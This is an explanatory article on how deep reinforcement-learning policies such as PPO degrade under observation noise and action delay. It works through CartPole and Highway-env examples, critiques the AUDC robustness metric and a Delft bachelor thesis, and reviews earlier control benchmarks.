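# How deep reinforcement-learning agents perform under observation noise and action delay: benchmarks, degradation curves and deployment safety

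## What noise and delay tests measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in total. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the trained function that maps the agent's observations to actions is called the *policy*.

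Engineers usually train policies in simulators, where a robot can fall repeatedly without damage. A simulator's sensors are exact and its actuators respond instantly unless someone adds noise or delay. On a real machine, a gyroscope reading is slightly wrong and arrives late, and the motor responds some milliseconds after the command. Researchers study this gap by adding random error to the policy's readings, or by delaying the readings or commands, and recording how far performance falls as the disturbance grows.

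The resulting figures are harder to compare than they look. A noise level of 0.1 can equal half the safe range of one variable but 4% of another's. Policies also differ in whether they were trained with the disturbance used in the test.

### One control step

The usual small example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, which documents the version most researchers use, four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The *return*, the sum of rewards over one episode, is therefore the number of steps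 the episode lasted, up to 500.

One cycle of observing and acting is a *control step*. At step $t$ the cart and pole are in a true state $s_t$. The sensors turn that state into an observation $o_t$, and the policy picks an action $a_t$ from it, say a push to the right. The motor then executes an action $\tilde a_t$, which in an ideal machine equals $a_t$. Physics carries the cart to the next state $s_{t+1}$, and the simulator pays the reward $r_{t+1}$:

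$$s_t \;\rightarrow\; o_t \;\rightarrow\; a_t \;\rightarrow\; \tilde a_t \;\rightarrow\; (s_{t+1},\, r_{t+1})$$

The physics takes only a few lines. In the appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, a variant of CartPole, the pole's angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - u\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}, \qquad u = \frac{F + m l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M},$$

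where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $F$ the push, $m$ the pole's mass, $M$ the total mass, $l$ half the pole's length and $g$ gravity. Gravity tips a leaning pole further over, and a push towards the lean counteracts it. The code then moves the angle forward by the *old* angular velocity before it updates that velocity. A push at step $t$ thus changes the velocities at $t+1$ and the angle only at $t+2$. The task contains a short lag before anyone adds a delay to it.

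A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes such a loop with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. CartPole fits this assumption in its *nominal condition*, the environment without added noise or delay. Each observation then contains the whole state, so a policy needs only the latest one.

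Noise takes that away. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Observation noise changes only the second factor, $p(o \mid s)$, the probability of each reading given the true state. The pole still falls the same way, but many true states can now produce the same reading, so the task becomes *partially observable*. Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and the angle sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. The reading then shows a lean to the left on about 31% of steps. The other three variables may still indicate the correct push, though their readings are noisy too. Earlier readings and pushes,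 which were redundant in the clean task, now hold information that the latest reading lacks.

In *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that disturbs over sixty simulated tasks, the environment computes the reward from the true state and the executed action. A lower CartPole return under noise therefore means that the pole actually fell sooner. The benchmark can also corrupt the reward signal on its way to the agent, but this matters only while a policy is still learning.

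### Noise in formulas

The simplest observation noise is a fresh random error on every variable at every step:

$$o_t = s_t + z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The *noise level* $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and the identity matrix $I$ means that the errors on different variables are independent. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, Rodić (2025) applies this formula with $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.5.

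Here $\sigma$ is *absolute*, meaning that every variable gets an error of the same numerical size, whatever its units. On CartPole, $\sigma = 0.1$ is 48% of the angle at which the episode ends but only 4% of the distance at which the cart runs out of track. *Relative* noise instead scales the error on variable $i$ to that variable's normal spread $\hat\sigma_i$, so that $\sigma_i = c\,\hat\sigma_i$ for a chosen fraction $c$. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of training methods meant to withstand disturbances, uses both kinds on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A weakness of relative noise is that the normal spread depends on which policy produced the reference data. A policy that holds the pole nearly still produces a small spread, so setting $c$ to 10% adds very little noise.

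Noise levels labelled with the same number can also differ in strength. Chen and colleagues test Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of only 0.058. Gu and colleagues describe the parameter $\sigma$ of their Gaussian noise as the variance. Taken literally, a value of 0.1 would then mean a standard deviation of 0.32.

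How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. Noise that the simulator redraws at every step tends to cancel: the average of $n$ readings of a fixed angle has an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so four readings halve it. In the example of the leaning pole, the chance of reading the wrong side would fall from 31% to 16%. (A real pole moves between readings, and a good filter has to allow for that.) A *bias* is different. The simulator draws an offset $b$ once, at the start of the episode, and holds it:

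$$o_t = s_t + b$$

Taking four readings does not reduce an offset that is the same in all of them. Chen and colleagues offer both errors that are redrawn and errors that are held constant, and Gu and colleagues similarly let a disturbance act step by step or episode by episode. All of these errors are random, whereas a *worst-case perturbation* is the error within a fixed size limit that harms the policy most.

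### Delay in formulas

*Action delay* is the time between the policy's choice of an action and its execution. With a delay of $\delta_a$ control steps, the motor executes an old command:

$$\tilde a_t = a_{t-\delta_a}$$

With $\delta_a = 2$, the policy may respond to a lean by choosing a push to the right while the cart is still carrying out the leftward push chosen two steps earlier. At the start of an episode there are no earlier commands to carry out, so Chen and colleagues repeat the first command until the delay has passed.

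*Observation delay* is the age of an observation when the policy receives it, so $o_t = s_{t-\delta_o}$ if there is no noise. With observation delay alone, the motor responds immediately, but to a decision based on where the pole used to be. If the policy has no memory and both delays are fixed, action delay and observation delay add up. The push applied at step $t$ depends on the state at step $t - \delta_a - \delta_o$, so except in the first few steps, how the total is split between the two delays makes no difference to the cart.

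Delay does not fit neatly into the factors of Wibowo and colleagues, because it makes the next state depend on an action from several steps earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore give latency its own category, separate from disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and rewards. Under delay, even an accurate latest observation is not enough to predict what happens next. Prediction also requires the list of actions sent since that observation. The observation and this list together form the *augmented state*.

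The unit used for delay also matters, because control steps vary in length. A step lasts 8 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests and 20 milliseconds on their simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, so a one-step delay is two and a half times as long on the humanoid. A command queue can delay actions only by whole steps. For observations, Chen and colleagues interpolate between stored readings, which lets them test delays of 2 to 4 milliseconds, less than one Hopper step.

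### PPO, and what one observation can carry

Most of the experiments that follow the effect of noise or delay on a standard learner use *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm: it runs the current policy for a while, estimates for each action how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result in that state (the *advantage* $\hat A_t$), and adjusts the network to make the better actions more probable. Large adjustments can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of the action taken, and maximizes

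$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the collected steps, and the clip function cuts the ratio off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with an advantage of 1. Raising its probability by 20% lifts the objective to 1.2, and raising it by 50% still gives 1.2, so the incentive to go further disappears. For an action with an advantage of −1 the objective goes flat once the probability has dropped by 20%. If an update makes that bad action 50% *more* probable, however, the minimum keeps the full penalty of −1.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit at all.

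PPO's clipping restrains how much the policy changes at a given state from one update to the next, but no term in the objective compares the policy's actions at neighbouring states. PPO can therefore train in small, stable steps and still produce a policy that reverses its push when the angle reading changes slightly. In a simulator without noise, such a policy may even be the right one to learn.

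Here, "standard PPO" means a feed-forward network trained without perturbations. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units for their robotics tasks, and Rodić's baseline is the same size. A feed-forward policy computes its action only from the current observation. This does not hurt its performance on clean CartPole, because the observation includes the velocities. Under noise, it cannot average readings, and a reading of 0.1 radians leads to the same choice (or the same odds between the two pushes) whether it came from a real lean or a sensor error. It also cannot detect a constant offset or account for pushes still waiting in a queue. If it trains with noise, it can learn to choose the action that works best on average across the states that could have produced a reading.

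A *recurrent policy* keeps a memory of earlier observations, often in the internal state of an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries over from step to step. The policy could learn to filter out noise by averaging over these observations, but this earns no extra reward in a noise-free simulator, where the latest reading is already exact.

### From a frozen policy to a degradation curve

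A *degradation curve* plots mean performance against the size of a perturbation. To make one, the experimenter trains a policy, freezes it to stop further learning, and runs it for many episodes at each of several perturbation sizes, starting from zero. The average return at each size gives one point. Because two training runs of the same code can produce quite different policies, the experimenter then repeats the whole procedure with a new training seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the random draws during learning.

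Rodić ran 100 episodes at each of six noise levels for each of five training seeds, or 3,000 episodes per curve. Chen and colleagues also used five seeds, with 20 episodes per condition. Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how one trained policy behaves, but only more seeds can show whether the training method usually produces such a policy. With five seeds, a claim about PPO rests on a sample of five, however many episodes each policy runs. An engineer installing one specific policy would instead want that policy's own curve.

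The shape of the curve also depends on how the task is scored. CartPole caps episodes at 500 steps, so without noise, a policy that could balance for 5,000 steps scores the same as one that could barely manage 600. Noise can shorten the first policy's potential balancing time considerably before its score drops. Averages can also hide variation between episodes. A mean of 250 steps could come from a policy that always lasts 250 steps, or from one that lasts 500 in half its episodes and fails almost immediately in the rest.

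The tests described so far use a *test-time perturbation*, which is applied after training and measures how fragile an existing policy is when conditions differ from those it learned in. Wibowo and colleagues define this case by the inequality $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{eval}}$. A *training-time perturbation* is present while the policy learns, and tests whether the algorithm can find a policy that works under that perturbation. If a policy is trained and tested with noise of 0.1, a good score shows that the noisy task is solvable, but not that the policy would perform well in conditions it was not trained for. Testing the same policy without noise shows how much training with noise reduced its performance in the nominal condition.

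Many tests mix conditions the policy saw in training with conditions it didn't. Chen and colleagues trained their humanoid policies with action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and included 80 milliseconds among the test conditions, which is 20 milliseconds beyond the training range. For a policy trained without delay, the same test would be 80 milliseconds beyond it, so comparing the two policies' scores would mostly measure the difference in training.

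### The area under the curve

Comparing whole curves is awkward, and Rodić condenses each one into a single number, the *area under the degradation curve* (AUDC), divided by nominal performance and by the width of the tested range:

$$\text{AUDC} = \frac{1}{(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})\,\mu(\sigma_{\min})}\int_{\sigma_{\min}}^{\sigma_{\max}} \mu(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

Here $\mu(\sigma)$ is the mean return at noise level $\sigma$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero. A policy scores 1 if it loses no return at any noise level, and 0.5 if it keeps half its nominal return on average across the range.

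Experiments supply only a handful of points, so the integral needs an approximation. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them. Take an invented policy with these results:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 400 | 380 | 300 | 180 | 100 |

Each strip is 0.1 wide, and its height is the mean of the values at its two ends: 390, 340, 240 and 140. The strips have areas of 39, 34, 24 and 14, which add up to 111. A policy that stayed at 400 throughout would have an area of 0.4 × 400 = 160, so the AUDC is 111/160, or about 0.69.

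The thesis also gives a discrete sum as an approximation of the integral, but the two do not agree. With six noise levels from 0 to 0.5, the printed sum gives a flat curve a score of 0.1, while the integral gives 1. Rodić reports one score of 0.80, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the results. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the integral is the better way to recompute the scores.

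Dividing by the nominal return works only where returns are positive. In FetchReachDense, a robot arm moves towards a target and the reward is the negative of its distance from the target, so the best possible return is 0. A policy whose return worsens from −1 to −4 would seem to have kept 400% of its performance. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scaling every return between two fixed reference values for the task, $100(\bar R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $\bar R$ is the mean return and $R_{\min}$ is often the return of a random policy.

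Even on CartPole, the AUDC depends on choices unrelated to the policy. If the experimenter had stopped the invented sweep at a noise level of 0.2, the same policy would have scored 0.91. Because each policy's score is normalized by its own nominal return, a mediocre policy can also score higher than a better one. A policy that earns 200 at every noise level has a perfect AUDC of 1, while the policy in the table has an AUDC of 0.69 even though it averages 277.5 over the same range.

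## Standard PPO on CartPole and Highway-env under Gaussian noise

Rodić's June 2025 bachelor thesis in computer science and engineering at Delft applied Gaussian noise to PPO policies on two tasks, CartPole and a highway simulator. University examiners check a bachelor thesis without outside peer review, and the lighter checking is noticeable. The thesis gives two different values for one training setting, and its best-performing variant changes from chapter to chapter. It does report enough numbers for a reader to redo part of the analysis.

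### The two tasks

The OCaml package *fehu*, which reimplements CartPole-v1 with the same constants, sets the control step at 0.02 seconds, so the policy chooses 50 pushes a second and a full 500-step episode lasts ten seconds. All four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 475, the mean return at which users customarily call the task solved.

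Highway-env is a driving simulator created by Édouard Leurent and now hosted by the Farama Foundation. Rodić used the highway-fast-v0 variant, in which the policy's car shares a straight three-lane road with 20 other cars for 30 seconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the policy acts once a second by default. It can speed up, slow down, move one lane left or right, or keep its current lane and speed, and a built-in controller steers the car. An episode has at most 30 decisions, compared with 500 on CartPole, and ends early if the car crashes.

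The reward takes some unpacking, because it determines what a fall in return means. In the source code, the Farama Foundation first computes

$$r = -c + 0.1\,\ell + 0.4\,v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is 0 in the left lane, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right, and $v$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30. The code then rescales the result so that it normally lies between 0 and 1:

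$$R = \frac{r + 1}{1.5}$$

The reward for each second is 0.67 at low speed in the left lane and 1 at full speed in the right lane. The reward for the step with the crash is at most 0.33. A car gets no reward while it is off the road, although the episode continues. A drive that lasts all 30 seconds without leaving the road therefore has a return between 20 and 30, depending on speed and lane.

The agent thus receives at least two thirds of the maximum reward for staying on the road without crashing. The reward has no term for keeping a safe distance. The Farama Foundation explains in its documentation that keeping a distance helps the agent only indirectly, because the car in front might brake at any time. A policy trained on exact readings may leave little margin for a wrong one.

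### Four variants, one training budget

Rodić compared standard PPO with three modified versions. Recurrent PPO adds an LSTM memory of 10 units after two feed-forward layers of 64 units each. Noisy-PPO keeps the feed-forward network but trains with Gaussian noise on its observations, and Recurrent-Noisy PPO combines the memory with the training noise. Rodić trained every variant for 100,000 steps in each environment, then ran the same test on each, using five seeds and 100 episodes at each of the six noise levels.

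The training budget came from pilot runs on CartPole alone. On highway-fast-v0 it covers about 3,300 complete drives, or more if many end in a crash. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses budgets of 500,000 steps on an older CartPole version and 1,000,000 on highway-fast-v0. Its budgets are not directly comparable with this one because they are for a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action. Still, a budget that was enough for standard PPO on CartPole may have been too small for a network with memory, or for driving.

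Rodić's recurrent policies also differed from standard PPO in their update schedule. Standard PPO collected 2,048 steps before each update and went over them four times, while recurrent PPO collected 512 steps and went over them ten times. Across 100,000 steps, standard PPO made roughly 200 passes over freshly collected data and recurrent PPO made nearly 2,000. Any difference in return between the two could therefore come from the memory or the update schedule.

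Rodić chose the memory size and training noise strength in small searches, with three policies per setting and 20 noise-free test episodes each. The searches therefore selected for performance in the nominal condition, and a different setting might have performed better under noise.

### How far standard PPO fell

On CartPole, standard PPO's mean return fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at $\sigma = 0.5$. On Highway-env, it fell from about 30 to 10. Both are drops of about two thirds, under noise that was absent from training.

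A CartPole return of 160 means that the pole stayed up for an average of 160 steps, or 3.2 seconds. The policy clearly failed the ten-second task, but it still made some use of its observations. A policy that always pushed the cart in the same direction would drop the pole after about nine steps.

On Highway-env, a return near 30 is close to the maximum and means the car drives at almost full speed, mostly in the right lane, and rarely crashes. Even the slowest drive that finishes on the road earns 20, so a single drive that returns 10 did not finish on the road. If it ended in a crash, the car had been driving for roughly 10 to 15 seconds.

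The figure of 10 is a mean, however, and the drives behind it could vary widely. It still puts a limit on the number of successes. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the drives lasted 30 seconds and stayed on the road. Each of them earned at least 20 and no other drive earned less than 0, so

$$20\,p \le 10, \qquad p \le 0.5$$

At least half the drives therefore ended in a crash or included time off the road. Crashes are the more likely explanation, because the policy only chooses lanes and a controller keeps the car in them. The true crash rate may have been much higher than half. Success rates would have settled the question, but Rodić lists them as a measure in the abstract and doesn't report them in the results.

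### Sigma in radians and metres

Rodić's noise is absolute and CartPole's variables are already in physical units, so $\sigma = 0.5$ means that the noise on the pole's angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. This is more than twice the 12 degrees at which the episode ends.

The velocities need a different yardstick, because they have no limit at which the episode ends. One option is the effect of a single push. With the constants in *package fehu* (a force of 10, a total mass of 1.1, a pole mass of 0.1 and a half-length of 0.5), a push on an upright, motionless pole gives it an angular acceleration of

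$$|\ddot\theta| = \frac{10/1.1}{0.5\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)} \approx 14.6 \text{ rad/s}^2$$

This changes the angular velocity by 0.29 radians per second over one 0.02-second step. Noise of 0.1 is about a third of that change, and noise of 0.5 is 1.7 times as large.

On Highway-env, the policy receives 25 numbers, five for each of five cars. The Farama Foundation's *Observations* page lists them as a presence flag, the position along and across the road, and the velocity in both directions. The first five numbers describe the policy's own car, and by default the others give positions and velocities relative to it. The simulator rescales positions and velocities from fixed ranges to −1 to 1 before the policy sees them. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.observation*, the default range is plus or minus five times the maximum speed for positions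 along the road, and plus or minus twice the maximum speed for velocities. The maximum speed is 40 metres per second in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, so these ranges are ±200 metres and ±80 metres per second. The range across the road is plus or minus the lane width times the number of lanes, which is ±12 metres for three of the 4-metre lanes in highway-env's *Lane* documentation. One unit of noise therefore equals 200 metres along the road, 12 metres across it, or 80 metres per second in velocity.

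| Variable | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 0.5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole angle | 5.7° | 28.6° | episode ends at 12° |
| CartPole: cart position | 0.1 | 0.5 | episode ends at 2.4 |
| CartPole: pole's angular velocity | 0.1 rad/s | 0.5 rad/s | one push changes it by 0.29 rad/s |
| Highway-env: position along the road | 20 m | 100 m | each car starts 20 to 27 m beyond the last |
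| Highway-env: position across the road | 1.2 m | 6 m | a lane is 4 m wide |
| Highway-env: velocity | 8 m/s | 40 m/s | other cars start at 21 to 24 m/s |

These errors are large for a driving task, even at the lowest noise level. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the error in position along the road is about as large as the initial spacing between cars. The velocity error is 8 metres per second, which is close to the highest speed at which the policy's car usually approaches traffic. The rewarded speeds are 20 to 30 metres per second, so it rarely approaches other cars at more than 9 metres per second. Lateral position is affected a little less. A car in the policy's own lane appears to be more than half a lane away in about 10% of readings at $\sigma = 0.1$, but in 74% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

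The noise also affects the presence flag, which is 1 for a real car and 0 for an empty row. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a real car's flag falls below 0.5 about 16% of the time. The row still contains a position and a velocity, whereas a real sensor that misses a car usually reports no values for it. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026), a study on predicting lane changes, adds noise in metres and metres per second and leaves binary variables clean, which makes a noise level much easier to interpret.

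The Highway-env figures assume that Rodić kept the default observation, because the thesis does not describe its scaling. One example configuration in the Farama Foundation's documentation uses narrower ranges of ±100 metres and ±20 metres per second, so an error of 0.5 would equal only 50 metres in position and 10 metres per second in velocity. Those errors would still be much larger than most vehicle sensors produce. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a study of an electric vehicle, puts noise above 0.05 on its own scale outside the accuracy of typical sensing hardware, and Rodić's lowest level above zero is 0.1.

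The conversion also shows why the same $\sigma$ has different effects in the two environments. On CartPole, the agent receives a new noisy reading every 0.02 seconds, so a single wrong push does limited damage because the next one can reverse it. On Highway-env, the car acts on each noisy reading for a full second, during which it travels five car lengths at 25 metres per second.

### Memory under noise

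Rodić reports the effect of memory as paired differences, calculated as Recurrent PPO's mean return minus standard PPO's for each seed and noise level. The table gives the average difference over five seeds. The text does not give Recurrent PPO's CartPole returns, but part of its curve can be recovered by adding the differences to standard PPO's returns.

Without noise, standard PPO earned nearly 500 and the recurrent policy earned 229 less, or about 271. At $\sigma = 0.5$, standard PPO earned about 160 and the recurrent policy earned 132 more, or about 292. For the noise levels in between, we can calculate only limits on the recurrent policy's return. No return can exceed 500, so a difference of −259 at $\sigma = 0.2$ means that the recurrent policy earned at most 241. The limits at 0.3 and 0.4 in the table also assume that standard PPO's return only falls as the noise grows.

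| Noise level | CartPole: recurrent minus standard | Recurrent PPO's CartPole return | Highway-env: recurrent minus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | about 271 | not given |
| 0.1 | −248 | at most 252 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | at most 241 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | 97 to 437 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | at least 281 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | about 292 | +3.6 |

The recurrent policy apparently did better under heavy noise than under light noise. The rise from 271 to 292 could be an error in reading the value of 160 off a graph, but the gap between 241 and 292 is harder to dismiss. Perhaps a half-trained policy lets the cart drift steadily towards one end of the track and heavy noise breaks up the drift, but this is a guess because Rodić does not report how the episodes ended.

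The recurrent policy had clearly not learned the task, since its noise-free return of 271 is far below the threshold of 475. A flat curve that starts this low is weaker evidence of robustness, because noise can't reduce the return as much when the policy already balances badly with exact readings.

Using earlier observations does not necessarily hurt performance without noise. Wang and colleagues trained DQN agents without noise on a version of CartPole capped at 200 steps. The agents scored 199.94 with only the latest reading and 199.50 with the last five. Stacking five readings is a simpler form of memory than an LSTM, and these agents had up to five times as many training steps as Rodić's. Still, the comparison suggests that Rodić's recurrent policy did worse because of its training, small memory or update schedule, not because it used memory at all.

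The crossover between the two policies is nevertheless well supported. On CartPole, standard PPO was better up to $\sigma = 0.3$ and Recurrent PPO was better from 0.4. On Highway-env, the crossover came between 0.2 and 0.3. The p-values match a paired t-test on five pairs, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ on CartPole the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 132 ± 27 steps for the mean difference. With a strict correction for all eleven tests, only the Highway-env results at 0.1 and 0.3 would lose significance.

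Without noise on CartPole, the paired differences had a standard deviation of only about 17 steps across the five seeds. Five separately trained networks that all fail at the task would usually differ by more than that. The test is correct for these numbers, but its small p-values depend on this unusually tight agreement, so the raw data, which Rodić says is available with the code, is worth checking.

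### How AUDC rewards a low start

In the results chapter, Recurrent PPO has the highest AUDC of all four variants on CartPole. It does not have the higher average return, however, and the paired differences are enough to prove this. Applying the trapezoid rule to them gives the average difference over the tested range:

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{-229.12 + 132.22}{2} - 247.58 - 258.87 - 62.98 + 120.62\right) \approx -99$$

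Across the noise range, the recurrent policy balanced the pole for 99 fewer steps per episode than standard PPO, or 91 fewer by a plain average of the six noise levels.

AUDC's normalization reverses the ranking. Let $A$ be standard PPO's average return over the range. The two scores are then approximately

$$\text{AUDC}_{\text{standard}} = \frac{A}{500}, \qquad \text{AUDC}_{\text{recurrent}} = \frac{A - 99}{271}$$

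If $A$ were 350, standard PPO would score 0.70 and the recurrent policy about 0.93, although the recurrent policy's average return would be 251. The recurrent policy scores higher whenever $A$ is above about 217. If standard PPO's curve falls from 500 to 160 without ever rising, the differences in the table imply that $A$ is at least 233. The recurrent policy therefore has a higher AUDC but a lower average return than standard PPO for every such curve.

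Highway-env has a milder version of the same problem. Between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, the differences between the two policies' returns almost cancel, and Recurrent PPO's average return is about 0.2 below standard PPO's. But Recurrent PPO started from a lower return, and Rodić reports a visibly higher AUDC for it than for standard PPO.

AUDC can describe a single policy, but it is not suitable for choosing between two. Dividing both policies' averages by the same number works better. In the CartPole example, dividing by the maximum of 500 would give scores of 0.70 and 0.50. Even these scores hide the crossover, where standard PPO went from being better by about 250 steps with light noise to being worse by about 130 with the heaviest noise. For someone who knows how noisy the sensors will be, that crossover matters more than any single score.

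### Noise in training, and the disputed winner

Training with noise produced the best Highway-env results under heavy noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the mean return was just over 18 for Noisy-PPO and slightly higher for Recurrent-Noisy PPO, compared with 10 for standard PPO. Adding the paired difference to standard PPO's mean gives about 13.6 for Recurrent PPO. Even the slowest complete drive earns 20, so some drives with the noise-trained policies must also have ended in a crash or left the road.

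Noisy-PPO may have learned mostly to slow down and stay in its lane, rather than to filter out the noise. With position errors of 100 metres, the observations contain little useful information about the traffic. A car that ignored them, slowed to 20 metres per second and stayed in its lane would start out slower than all the traffic around it, and it would earn at least 0.67 for every second without a crash. Slowing down is sensible when the sensors are poor, but Rodić could have checked whether the policy was doing this or filtering out noise by reporting speeds, or by testing a policy that receives no observations.

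The strength of the training noise is uncertain. The description of the method gives it in square brackets as "e.g., 0.1", which looks like a placeholder that Rodić forgot to replace. The search for the best setting also selected 0.1, but Rodić reports 0.2 for the final training runs. The difference affects how to read Noisy-PPO's curve, because Wang and colleagues advise matching training noise to test noise, since a mismatch lowers return. In either case, test levels from 0.3 upwards exceeded the noise used in training.

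The text gives no CartPole return for either noise-trained variant, and Rodić's descriptions conflict. According to the abstract, Noisy-PPO performs as well at high noise levels as it does without noise. In the results chapter, however, the two variants with memory perform better than the two without it as noise increases, and Noisy-PPO's AUDC is only somewhat better than the baseline's. The only exact score in the chapter is 0.80, for Recurrent-Noisy PPO.

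Rodić also names different overall winners in different parts of the thesis. In the results chapter, Recurrent PPO has the highest AUDC on CartPole and Recurrent-Noisy PPO has the highest on Highway-env. In the conclusion, Rodić gives the highest AUDC in both environments to Noisy-PPO. In the thesis abstract, Rodić attributes the largest gains to the combination of memory and training noise, but cites as evidence the performance of Noisy-PPO, which has no memory. In a slightly different abstract in the university repository, Rodić credits training noise alone.

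The statistical tests do not settle the question. Rodić concludes that paired t-tests confirmed the gains of both noise-trained variants at every noise level, but both tables of tests compare only Recurrent PPO with standard PPO. The AUDC scores cannot settle it either, because they favour policies that start with low performance. The faulty discrete formula for AUDC matters less here because it shrinks every score by about the same factor, so correcting it would be unlikely to change the ranking.

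One caption in the thesis describes AUDC as a measure of robustness to "Gaussian noise and action delay". Rodić did not test any of the four variants under action delay and lists it as future work, so the phrase is probably left over from an earlier plan.

The best-supported finding is that standard PPO loses about two thirds of its return at $\sigma = 0.5$ in both environments. This finding does not depend on AUDC or on the uncertain training noise, and the text reports the same values, in the direction the paired tests imply. The crossover with Recurrent PPO also holds, but only for these policies and their training schedules. On Highway-env, training noise probably has a real benefit, given the gap between 18 and 10, though no test of this was published. The CartPole evidence does not justify naming a best variant. Under the default scaling, the lowest noise level already adds 20 metres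 of error to every car's position, so the Highway-env curve has no points in the range where a working vehicle sensor would normally operate.

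## Earlier control benchmarks with built-in noise and delay

Rodić left action delay for future work, but researchers had been testing delay and noise on small control tasks for years. Between 2016 and 2022, three groups built such disturbances into public benchmarks. Only the most recent study includes results for PPO.

### Noise and delay as one condition

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presented 31 simulated tasks. Five of them are classic small problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, driving a weak car out of a valley (mountain car), swinging up a two-link arm (acrobot), and balancing a two-link pole. Each of the five has a variant with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on the observations and a delay of three control steps on the actions. This delay lasts 0.15 seconds in the first three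 tasks and 0.06 seconds in the other two.

Duan and colleagues trained the agents under the noise and delay, using a recurrent policy with 32 LSTM units. Two of the seven algorithms they ran on these variants, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and the truncated natural policy gradient (TNPG), limit how far each update moves the policy, as the later PPO does. The table shows TRPO's scores on the original tasks, on the variant with noise and delay, and on two other variants, one that removes the velocity readings and one that changes the physics, such as the pole's length, from episode to episode.

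| Task | Original task (500 steps) | Noise and delay (100 steps) | No velocity readings (100 steps) | Changing physics (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | 4,869.8 | 606.2 | 960.2 | 980.3 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 247.2 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| Mountain car | −61.7 | −60.2 | −64.2 | −61.6 |
| Acrobot | −326.0 | −149.6 | −83.3 | −170.9 |

Most of TRPO's fall from 4,870 to 606 on cart-pole balancing comes from the variants' shorter episodes. The reward is about 10 per step, so the highest possible score is about 5,000 in the original task and 1,000 in the variants. As a share of the maximum, TRPO's score fell from 97% to 61%. These percentages are still not directly comparable, because the original task used a feed-forward network and 500 rounds of training, while the variants used a recurrent network and 300 rounds. The scores are also averaged over all of training, so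 an agent that learned slowly but balanced perfectly at the end would score badly.

The three variants share their episode length, network and training budget, so comparing them with each other is fairer. On cart-pole balancing, noise and delay hurt performance far more than missing velocities or changing physics did. On the acrobot, they hurt it more than missing velocities but less than changing physics. None of the three made much difference on mountain car, probably because the car is slow and a late push doesn't make anything fall over. The two-link pole has a specified noise level and delay but no published score.

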